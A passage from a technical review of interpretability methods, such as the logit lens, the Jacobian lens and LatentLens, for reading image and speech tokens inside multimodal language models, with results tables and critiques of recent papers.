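| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Printed text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Surroundings | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |

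For attributes, comparisons and relations, the logit lens scored within 0.02 of random in this model and a second one. Phukan and colleagues propose an alternative, ContextualLens, which averages the vectors of the answer's words in a middle layer and finds the most similar image patch. At that layer, the vector for "green" in a sentence about a jacket represents the jacket's green rather than green in general. On counting questions, where no patch looks like the word "two", ContextualLens still does worse than the plain probability of the answer.

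### Training for readable patches

Another approach is to give image positions the target that they lack. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with an additional loss. For a word v and the set B of image positions inside the object's bounding box, it is

L = −avg log P(v | hᵢ) − avg log(1 − P(v | hⱼ))

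where the first average runs over positions i in B and the second over positions j outside it. The loss falls when patches in the box produce "cat" and other patches do not. Training adds half of L to the usual next-word loss, and applies it only in the last layer.

The maps became much clearer. The base Qwen2.5-VL had produced sparse and confusing ones, which ordinary fine-tuning barely improved. The results for this model were:

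| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the map with the described object (RefCOCOg) | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy on "Is there a …?" | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| The same test, after training only to locate objects | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Median error when pointing at new kinds of objects, in pixels | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
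| Accuracy on general questions about images (VQAv2) | 80.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the new maps as more faithful, meaning they better reflect what the model associates with each patch. The evidence for this is mixed. The maps come from the last layer's output at image positions, which the model discards, so replacing that output with noise would not change the answer. The better answers must therefore come from changes in earlier layers, which the additional loss also affects because its gradient runs back through them.

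Those changes seem to be real improvements in how the model locates objects, but readability may not be the cause. The bounding boxes gave the model information about where objects are, and it might have improved as much if the loss had used arbitrary codes instead of words. Comparing the two kinds of training would show whether the words matter.

The loss can also train the model to label patches wrongly. A box around a cat usually includes some floor, and the loss rewards "cat" at those patches too. If the target is "a woman in a blue shirt" and a second woman stands outside the box, the loss penalises "woman" at her patches. A model trained this way could produce a tidy map that is wrong about what the picture shows.

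Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's explanation for the poor original maps, that image tokens lose their local content as they mix with text, is also doubtful. As *Encoded but Unused* points out, image tokens cannot attend to the question that follows them, so only text placed before the image could mix in. A simpler explanation is that the model is not trained to predict words at image positions.

So far, this training has made the maps more accurate at showing where objects are. Accuracy scores cannot establish whether the maps explain the model's answers. For example, if a map clearly shows a cat but the model answers that there is none, the map does not explain that answer.

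### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, changes the tool instead of the model. It uses an average derivative to approximate the layers that the logit lens skips. For image positions, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(q) / ∂hₗ(p),  scores = U · norm(Jₗ h)

where p is a position in layer l and q is a later text position in the last layer. The matrix Jₗ describes how a small change at p would typically affect the text that follows. A high score for "dog" therefore means that the vector tends to make the model write "dog" later on, which is a more sensible question to ask about an image position than what the next word would be.

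The logit lens and the Jacobian lens can disagree. Suppose the unembedding matrix represents "grass" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and the remaining layers rotate every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. Given the vector (1, 0) from an early layer, the logit lens scores "grass" highest, while the Jacobian lens first rotates the vector to (0, 1) and so scores "dog" highest.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, found almost this pattern in GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They kept the model frozen and trained only a projector to connect it to an image encoder. In pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" everywhere in the early layers, and ranked "dog" higher at the dog's patches only from the middle layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "dog" higher at those patches from layer 12 of 78, and still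 ranked "grass" higher at the grass patches.

Lee and colleagues also compared "dog" with "cat" on six pictures of each animal, in case the model preferred one word regardless of the picture. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer onward. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and favoured "dog" even at the cats' patches until about layer 45. A linear probe could already separate objects from background almost perfectly in the projector's output, which suggests that the information is present in the early layers but the logit lens fails to read it.

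The projected vectors were also no closer to the vocabulary than random vectors. After centring, their average cosine with the nearest token embedding was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. In this model, image vectors were far from every word and unreadable with the logit lens, yet the model could use them. When the researchers added the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" at the dog's positions, the score for "cat" rose above the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding the row for "cat" from the unembedding matrix, the direction the logit lens uses, had this effect in at most one trial.

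These tests compared only two words at a time. Huang and Wang ranked the whole vocabulary and found that, at image positions, the Jacobian lens placed "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks among the top items for almost every picture. Subtracting the average vector of ordinary photographs moved the object's name much higher. This is the same centring that helps with distance measurements, but it also removes anything common to most photographs from the lens's output. They report that, with this correction, the lens finds colours and materials as well as objects at individual patches.

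The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may not hold in other models. Lee and colleagues repeated the dog and cat test on frozen Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each with its own projector. The Jacobian lens gave weak results that faded with depth in the two larger models, and it worked only in the last layers of the smallest. The logit lens worked better in the late layers of all three. The models answered the questions about the pictures correctly, so they must have used the image vectors in a form that neither tool captured well. They differ from GLM-5.2 in family, training and size, and four models are too few to determine which difference matters.

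## Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both describe image vectors using the model's vocabulary. In some models, neither gives sensible words even though the model answers questions about the picture correctly. This may be because the vocabulary is a poor set of references. A word's vector stops resembling its row in the token table after a few layers, and it resembles its output row only near the end. If image vectors resemble the vectors that words have in the middle layers, neither lens would show it.

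Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens to test this idea. It compares image vectors with the vectors that the same language model produces for words in sentences.

### One procedure with three sets of references

Nearest-token reading, the logit lens and LatentLens all follow the same steps. Each has a set of reference vectors r₁, …, r_N with a label for each one. For a vector h, the tool computes

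sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ)

for every reference, then returns the labels with the highest scores.

| Tool | Reference vectors | Similarity f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-token reading | Rows of the token table | Cosine | A vocabulary item |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Dot product, normally after rescaling h | A vocabulary item |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words in captions, from eight layers | Cosine | A word and its caption |

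To build the references, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions through the language model as plain text. The captions come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions with phrases such as "multiple cows standing in a field". At each token, the researchers saved the residual-stream vector from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and from two layers near the top. To limit storage, they kept at most 20 randomly chosen examples of each vocabulary item per layer. The captions contain 26,862 different items, so the collection has at most

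26,862 × 20 × 8 ≈ 4.3 million

vectors. Building it takes about 13 hours for each language model and fills about 26 gigabytes. After that, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per picture.

LatentLens computes the cosine similarity between a visual token and every stored vector, whatever layer the stored vector came from. The best match for a visual token at the input may therefore come from a later layer, such as layer 16.

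Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "large stone tower with gold clocks" the vector for "clocks" can contain information about the tower and the gold, but the vector for "tower" contains nothing about the clocks. When LatentLens matches an image token to a word, the comparison therefore covers only that word and the words before it. Krojer and colleagues examined 50 cases where the matched word fitted the picture. They judged that the preceding words improved the description in 64%, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

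### An example patch

One of their randomly chosen examples is a patch from a picture of a table setting, read at the input of a model that combines Llama-3-8B with CLIP. The projector has turned the patch into a vector, and no layer of the language model has changed it yet. The nearest rows of the token table are "planted", "opies" and "avou". The logit lens returns "uzey" and other fragments. The three best matches from LatentLens are words in these captions:

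- "a vase sitting on a square table"
- "water glass on a white tablecloth"
- "cup and saucer on a wooden table"

The captions all describe a table with something on it, but they differ on the object and the surface. The vector probably represents something like an object on a table, and each caption adds details that may not be in the picture. The content shared by several matches is therefore more reliable than the wording of any one of them.

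Some results are poor. At another randomly chosen patch, the best match was a stray square bracket in the middle of a caption.

At an image patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word. LatentLens labels a vector by its resemblance to the model's representation of a word, so it is less likely to return a word that would come next.

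### How often the labels fit

Krojer and colleagues tested the three tools on the nine models they had trained, each of which pairs a frozen OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B with CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2. They also tested six released models. For most of these, the developers had also trained the language model on images. For each of the nine models, Krojer and colleagues read 100 patches at nine layers.

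OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the labels. It received the picture with a red box around the visual token and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the tool's five best words. It could mark a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 placed at least one of the five words in any of these categories. The captions were left out because including them made GPT-5's judgements less consistent.

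The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. GPT-5 applied the criteria much as the researchers did, but this does not show whether the criteria were strict enough.

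Averaged over all 15 models and the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with nearest-token reading and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine trained models, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. The other two varied more. Nearest-token reading scored 34–62% at the input in models built on OLMo, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens scored below 25% in the early layers of all nine models and reached 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models.

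The tuned lens might seem a good way to fix the logit lens in early layers. It learns a correction for each layer,

ĥ = h + Wh + b

and applies the unembedding matrix to ĥ. Training brings the resulting word probabilities close to those of the last layer. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens, but it rarely helped:

| Model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
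| Llama-3-8B + SigLIP | 62.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B + DINOv2 | 77.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 74.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 72.3% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

This is probably because the tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer's word probabilities, which need not describe the picture at image positions. Even a tuned lens that predicted them perfectly would be no more readable than the last layer. In the OLMo model, the tuned lens improved the score in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31, where the plain logit lens works well.

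### What affects the score

Krojer and colleagues then retrained the model that combines OLMo with CLIP, changing one part of the training each time. For each version, they counted how many of a token's five best matches were the same as in the original model.

| Version | Interpretable tokens | Matches shared with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
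| A single matrix as the projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained only to say whether an object is at the top or bottom | 38.1% | 0.0 |

The single matrix did as well as the original three-layer network. A matrix can only rotate and stretch the encoder's vectors, so much of the structure that makes the resulting vectors readable must already exist in the encoder's output.

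Training with a different seed changed half of the matches, though mostly to words with similar meanings. A patch's label can therefore change between training runs even if the model works equally well, which is another reason not to read too much into the exact words.

The task affects how readable the image vectors are. In the last version, the model only had to answer "top" or "bottom", which does not require describing the image, and its image vectors were much less readable. In a talk at the Bau Lab (2026), Krojer suggested that the method works as well as it does because the models are trained on captioning.

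DINOv2's developers trained it on images without any text, but its vectors were about as readable as those from the other encoders. This suggests that an encoder can develop language-like categories from images alone. Models using DINOv2 wrote much worse captions, however. Llama-3 with DINOv2 had 77.4% interpretable tokens and a caption score of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 62.3% and 7.0 for Llama-3 with SigLIP. The interpretability score therefore does not measure how much a model understands about a picture. Some DINOv2 labels were more general. For printed text, they included words such as "screenshot" where a CLIP model gave the printed word itself, and GPT-5 could accept both.

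Using far fewer references reduced the share of interpretable tokens surprisingly little. On three of the models, the share was 71.6% with the full collection, 72.5% with a random tenth of it, 67.3% with a hundredth and 58.4% with a thousandth, which is at most about 4,300 vectors. Krojer and colleagues conclude that a smaller collection mainly makes the descriptions less precise. But a score as high as 58.4% with so few references also suggests that GPT-5 accepted fairly loose matches.

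### Chance matches

The instructions to GPT-5 were generous. Abstract words could include "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". One acceptable word in five was enough, so luck could also play a part. If GPT-5 accepted an irrelevant word 10% of the time, and the five words were independent, at least one would pass in

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of cases.

A shuffled-image control would measure how often the words fit a patch by chance. Researchers would show GPT-5 the five words for one patch together with a patch from a different picture. Words such as "white" and "tree" would still pass whenever they happened to fit the new patch. Krojer and colleagues do not report such a control.

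Two of their results give a rough idea of what it might show. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, LatentLens scored about 12%. The model trained on the top-or-bottom task scored 38%, and the words that GPT-5 accepted for it were the same few general ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Suppose that a share g of tokens have labels that really fit, and the others pass at a chance rate c. Then

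score = g + (1 − g)c, so g = (score − c) / (1 − c)

For the original model's score of 72.3%, g would be about 69% if c were 12%, and about 55% if c were 38%. The main finding would probably still hold with a control, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Swapping patches within the same picture would also help, because about 16% of the interpretations described something outside the box. If the score barely changed after the swap, the labels would describe the picture as a whole rather than the patch.

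The comparison between the tools is more reliable than the scores, because GPT-5 judged every tool in the same way. But LatentLens had two advantages. Its references come only from captions, whereas the vocabulary also contains pieces of code and fragments from many languages. It can also use the caption to complete a fragment, for example turning "elf" into "belfry". Limiting nearest-token reading to items that occur in the captions would show how much of the difference comes from context and how much from a better choice of words.

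### The Mid-Layer Leap

Since LatentLens searches all the stored layers together, it also shows which layer of text an image vector resembles most. Even at the input, image vectors mostly matched words from around layers 8 to 16 rather than the earliest layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most matches for input vectors came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the image vector was taken from.

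Krojer said at the Bau Lab that a programming error led to the discovery. The code was meant to compare vectors from the same layer, but it compared them all with vectors from layer 8, and this produced good labels for the input vectors.

The leap explains how LatentLens can outperform nearest-token reading even at the input, where both tools use the same image vectors but compare them with different references. The image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so its vectors may start out more like words that have gained context over several layers than like rows of the token table.

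Image vectors change less than text vectors as they pass through the model. Their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text vectors it had often fallen below 0.4 by layer 4. The image vectors' greater length probably contributes to this difference.

Vector length might also explain a result from early in training. After 1,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in the first two layers tested, but only 17% were in the later ones. By 6,000 steps, the figure was about 75% in both. The projector may first learn the right directions and then make the vectors long enough to keep those directions through the network. Krojer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Shukor and Cord's earlier finding that projected vectors grow longer during training.

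All six released models showed a leap too, though it was sometimes smaller. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the input image vectors mostly matched text vectors from layer 4. From layer 1 onward, image vectors mostly matched text vectors from the same layer. They also changed much more than in the frozen models, with their cosine similarity to the input falling from 0.96 to 0.10. Training the language model on images may teach it to process them more like words.

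A high cosine with text vectors at layer 8 does not prove that the model treats an image vector like a word at that layer. All the text vectors at a layer share a common component, and an image vector could match one layer better than another just because the component shared by image vectors points in a similar direction. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few unusually large coordinates dominated the cosines and found no systematic evidence that they did. But a common component can be spread over many coordinates, so this check doesn't rule out that explanation.

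Experiments by Fan and colleagues provide independent support. Their versions of LLaVA-1.5 worked about as well when image vectors skipped the first few layers, as we would expect if the vectors needed little processing there. The leap may also affect sparse autoencoders, since researchers usually train each one on text vectors from a single layer.

### Hubs and rescaling

In tests on released models, LatentLens initially scored 86% in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to the search rather than to image vectors being less similar to language. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2-VL-7B, a few stored vectors were hubs, the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens whatever the picture showed.

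*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) explains that hubs distort a search because a hub can be among the ten nearest neighbours of a hundred other vectors, but most of those hundred cannot be among its own ten. Hubs are common when vectors have many dimensions. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), researchers had shown by 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data, and have since developed many methods for reducing them.

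Hubs can take up several of the five places in a list of matches. A good match in sixth place then never reaches GPT-5, so the token looks uninterpretable.

The correction rescales each coordinate k of a vector:

zₖ = (hₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ is the coordinate's average and σₖ its standard deviation. Krojer and colleagues calculated these separately for image and text vectors, using inputs that were not in the test. The subtraction is the same centring that helps with distance measurements. The division prevents the coordinates that vary most from dominating the cosine.

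Suppose that, after subtracting the averages, a dog image is (10, 2), the word "dog" is (0, 2) and the word "the" is (10, 0). The image has a cosine of 0.98 with "the" and only 0.20 with "dog". Any other image with a large positive first coordinate would also match "the". If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The image then has a cosine of 0.45 with "the" and 0.89 with "dog".

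After rescaling, the scores in all three models stayed at roughly 50–80% in every layer, with GPT-5 judging the same pictures as before. The rescaling uses no matched pairs of images and words, so it can't have learned the right labels, as a trained classifier might. The better labels must reflect structure already in the vectors. The overall average of 68% seems to predate this correction, so it may be too low, leaving aside chance matches.

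Rescaling has two drawbacks. Like centring alone, it removes whatever all the pictures share, and it gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. Krojer and colleagues report the corrected scores only for these three models. It would be useful to know whether the Mid-Layer Leap looks the same after rescaling, since hubs from one layer could make that layer appear to be the best match.

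Hubs may also have affected a comparison with another tool. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, from September 2026, builds a "verbalization lens" from the attention heads that a model uses to read printed words. It adds up the matrices that determine what those heads output,

L = Σ W_O W_V,  scores = U · norm(Lh)

and so applies the unembedding matrix after a change of coordinates taken from the model's own weights. With the same instructions for GPT-5, this lens did about as well as LatentLens in three models and 40.5 points better in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. That is one of the three models with hubs, so the difference might be much smaller after rescaling. The paper also found blank tokens with high cosines among the LatentLens matches, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and had to filter them out. These may have been hubs as well.

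The verbalization lens also gives readable words at the input. Because the two tools use different references, this makes it more likely that the information is already present at the input. It also shows that comparing image vectors with the vocabulary can work in early layers if the tool first transforms the vectors suitably.

### Caption-like labels and the model's behaviour

LatentLens always returns words from its captions, so it can find only meanings that people express in short descriptions of photographs. Nouns made up about 45–50% of its matches. Colour words fell from 5–6% in the early layers to about 3% in the late layers, and words for shape and texture stayed below 1%. Image vectors may contain little information about texture, or the captions may rarely mention it. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for nouns may come partly from Visual Genome. They also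 expect worse results on specialised scientific images and on cultures that the captions cover poorly.

A missing description can lead to a misleading label. In an example Krojer gave at the Bau Lab, the captions described part of a picture as a man wearing white stripes. A language model that could not see the picture then rewrote the caption several times, and the software kept the versions with the highest cosines, ending with "colorful fish with white stripes". In the paper's test on 20 visual tokens, rewriting raised the cosine for 17, by an average of 0.017. For a patch of a building, "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" became "grand arched beige building", and the cosine rose from 0.415 to 0.463. These gains are small, and a caption's cosine can rise without the caption describing the picture any better.

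LatentLens has not yet shown that the model uses the information described by the labels LatentLens gives to visual tokens. Krojer and colleagues replaced the tokens that LatentLens could not interpret with an average image vector. In some models, this did more damage than replacing the interpretable tokens, and in others it did much less. They considered the results too preliminary to include among their findings. They suggest editing a visual token so that its nearest neighbours change, then checking whether the model's caption or answer changes to match. Krojer is optimistic that it often would.

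## Decoding speech and audio tokens

Speech has a transcript, so researchers can count how often a word-based tool returns the word the speaker said. Labels for image patches are harder to check because a patch has no single correct description. Audio can also show how these tools handle content that is not words, such as pitch, loudness, emotion, the speaker's identity and sounds other than speech.

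A spoken word usually spans several audio tokens, which complicates the scoring. Depending on the model, one projected vector covers between 40 and 340 milliseconds of sound, so a word that lasts half a second may have 12 vectors or only one or two. Suppose that a word counts as found if any of its vectors matches it, and that an irrelevant vector matches 5% of the time. A word with 12 vectors would then pass by chance in

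1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

of cases, compared with about 10% for a word with two. Scores from different models are therefore difficult to compare without a baseline for chance.

### Transcription, translation and transliteration

The tokens nearest to projected speech embeddings can look like a badly misspelt transcript. In *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising*, Carofilis, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) quote an example from earlier work on speech recognition, in which "yes that would be" became "mmy Z YesssS S SGS that Will B be S S". They suggest that the language model treats such input as noisy text and cleans it up.

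*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar patterns in three more general models, two of which use Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, as their encoder.

| Model | Speech encoder | Projector | Sound per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Whisper, plus an encoder for other sounds | Q-Former | 340 ms |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper, trained further | MLP | 40 ms |
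| Phi-4-Multimodal | Its own | MLP | 80 ms |

They took 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages and found the nearest token to each audio vector q by

cos(q − m, eᵢ − m)

where eᵢ is a row of the token table and m is the average row. This centres the words but not the audio vectors, so an offset that the audio vectors share could still produce hubs.

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues then classified each spoken word by its nearest tokens. A word counted as transcribed if one of these tokens matched it exactly, and otherwise as translated if one matched its translation. Failing that, it counted as semantically related if a token had a similar meaning, or as transliterated if the tokens contained at least half of its speech sounds in the right order. These rules are fairly generous. For example, the French "mardi" (Tuesday) counted as semantically related because its nearest token was "Sunday". Even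 so, at most about half of the words fell into any of the four categories.

Most of the nearest tokens were English, whatever the language of the recording. English made up over 90% of them in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal, while Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese tokens. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the tokens were often translations of the speech, even for languages absent from these models' instruction training. In Phi-4-Multimodal, they more often resembled the sound of the speech. For example, the tokens for the French "mari" (husband) were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

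Ògúnrèmí and colleagues think that the encoder's training explains this difference. OpenAI trained Whisper to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe it, whereas Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. The projector type is a less likely cause. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal both use an MLP but behave differently, while SALMONN uses a Q-Former and behaves like Qwen2-Audio. But the three models also differ in their language models and training data. A better test would be to train the same projector on two encoders, only one of which had learned to translate.

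The nearest tokens also miss much of what the vectors contain. Qwen2-Audio transcribed French speech in French 97% of the time, with about 20 errors per 100 words, so its vectors must preserve the French wording even where their nearest tokens are English. Linear probes also recover information that the nearest tokens miss. The table compares the encoder's output with the projector's. The last column shows how well the similarity between sentences' average vectors correlates with people's judgements of how similar the sentences are.

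| Model | Speech sounds identified | Words identified | Agreement with people on sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3% → 74.2% | 78.3% → 69.7% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| SALMONN | 84.3% → 69.7% | 52.9% → 38.8% | 0.47 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8% → 32.4% | 12.3% → 32.3% | 0.21 → 0.54 |

The two projectors that follow Whisper lose some detail about sounds and words. In SALMONN, some of this loss is unavoidable because one vector covers three or four speech sounds. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues conclude from the nearest tokens that Phi-4-Multimodal's vectors do not seem to represent meaning. However, Phi-4-Multimodal's agreement with people rose to 0.54, compared with 0.13 for Qwen2-Audio. Similar sentences often share words, so vectors that encoded only sounds could produce some of this agreement. But the vectors may well contain meaning that their nearest tokens do not show.

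### Transcripts in the deeper layers

A transcript could also form later, inside the language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) suggests that many speech models work like a cascade, which first transcribes the speech and then passes the text to an ordinary language model. To look for the transcript, Billa applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, a speech model based on Llama-3.1-8B, as they processed 1,000 recordings. The score was the share of decoded tokens that appear anywhere in the true transcript. A separate probe predicted the speech letter by letter.

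| Layer | Ultravox, logit lens | Ultravox, letters from probe | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens | Qwen2-Audio, letters from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

In both models, the logit lens finds almost nothing in the first half of the layers. Its score then rises to 0.34 in Ultravox and peaks at 0.23 in layer 28 of Qwen2-Audio. The comparison is rough because Billa decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but every position in Qwen2-Audio, presumably including the written prompt.

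Unlike the logit lens, the probe recovers half of the letters in Qwen2-Audio at layer 0, so much of the transcript is already present there, in a form that does not match the unembedding matrix. Image tokens in GLM-5.2 showed the same kind of gap between probe and logit lens.

Some of the late matches may not be transcription either. For a sentence that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the text decoded from Ultravox was "the House of Commons in July". The month is wrong but plausible as a continuation, and the last layer normally predicts continuations. The score also ignores word order, and common words such as "the" can raise it.

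Billa trained further probes to predict pitch and energy, which is a measure of loudness. Their score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In Qwen2-Audio, the score for energy was 0.92 at layer 0 and still 0.87 at layer 24, while the score for pitch fell from 0.63 to 0.49. In Ultravox, the scores at layer 24 were 0.83 and 0.34. A decoded transcript could not express either quantity, however accurate it was.

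### What the decoded text can explain

Billa also tested whether the text from the logit lens was enough to reproduce Ultravox's answers. A second copy of Llama-3.1-8B received the same question, with the text decoded at layer 31 in place of the recording. The last column gives the agreement between the two models' answers as Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Ultravox, accuracy | Llama with decoded text, accuracy | Kappa |
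|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.94 |
| Positive or negative review | 84.2% | 51.3% | 0.14 |
| Common-sense questions | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.25 |
| Emotion in dialogue | 42.1% | 22.4% | 0.15 |

A few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. Accuracy on reviews fell to chance, probably because losing a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning. Ultravox judged the same recordings correctly 84% of the time, so its vectors must contain wording that the logit lens missed.

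There is good evidence that Ultravox relies on the words. Billa compared it with a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the speech and passed the text to the same Llama model. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases.

A second causal test is harder to interpret. Billa used LEACE, which removes the directions a linear classifier could use to predict a property. Removing 159 directions that predict a recording's first word reduced accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3% on every task in both models. Removing 159 random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the models need their internal text representations.

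These scores are suspiciously low, though. A model that had lost only the transcript could still guess, and would get about half of the reviews right. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers. Billa applied the erasure both while the model processed the audio and while it wrote its answer, so the erasure may have damaged the model's general ability to produce text. Erasing only at the audio positions would be a fairer test.

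### Discrete speech units

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that receive speech as discrete units, each with its own row in the token table. The models learned from interleaved sequences, in which some words of a sentence were text and the others were runs of speech units. They learned only to predict the next token, and each word appeared in only one form, so they had no direct training in transcription.

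A word counted as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any of its positions, in any layer. The table gives the share of recovered words for short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and for 2,100 natural recordings.

| Model | Speech | Logit lens | LatentLens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1/3 interleaved data | Synthetic | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
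| | Natural | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2/3 interleaved data | Synthetic | 49.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| | Natural | 57.7% | 51.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 1/3 interleaved data | Synthetic | 32.9% | 58.7% | 87.1% |
| | Natural | 40.8% | 43.6% | 88.0% |

This way of counting gives each word many chances to pass, since a typical word has six positions and the Llama models have 28 layers. Sternberg and colleagues therefore applied the same rule to unrelated words of similar frequency. For the first model's synthetic prompts, these passed only 15% of the time with LatentLens and 9% with the probe. The logit lens's score fell from 62% to 34% when only the word's last position counted, and to 37% when the word had to rank first. The methods do recover words, but the correct word is usually readable at only one or two positions.

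In both Llama models, LatentLens did better than the logit lens on synthetic prompts and worse on natural speech. The references for LatentLens were the words in the test recordings plus some random others, each averaged over many sentences, so a more varied set of recordings adds more words that could be matched instead of the correct one. Natural speech may therefore score worse without being less like text inside the model. In the first model, the pass rate for unrelated words fell from 14.8% to 6.3% on natural speech, as it would with a longer list of references. The probe's scores hardly changed.

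Sternberg and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama model on different data. The logit lens recovered 49% of the words in synthetic prompts when training began from a pretrained text model and a third of the data was interleaved. It recovered 4% without interleaved data, and 2% when training began from random weights. A pretrained text model and interleaved data both seem necessary for high recovery, but the logit lens recovered only 3% when five-sixths of the data was interleaved. These comparisons used only the logit lens, which can miss words that a model represents in another form.

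Text appears at a different depth in these models than in Ultravox. In one Llama model, the logit lens mostly decoded speech units in the first few layers, then text until about layer 25, then speech units again. The switch back happens because the last layers have to predict the next speech unit. Projected audio has no next unit to predict, which may be why Ultravox's text was clearest in the last layer.

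Some errors suggest that the models identify words by their sound. "Kingdom" first appeared as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack", and "lime" sometimes became "line". Guessing from context would be unlikely to produce "line" for "lime".

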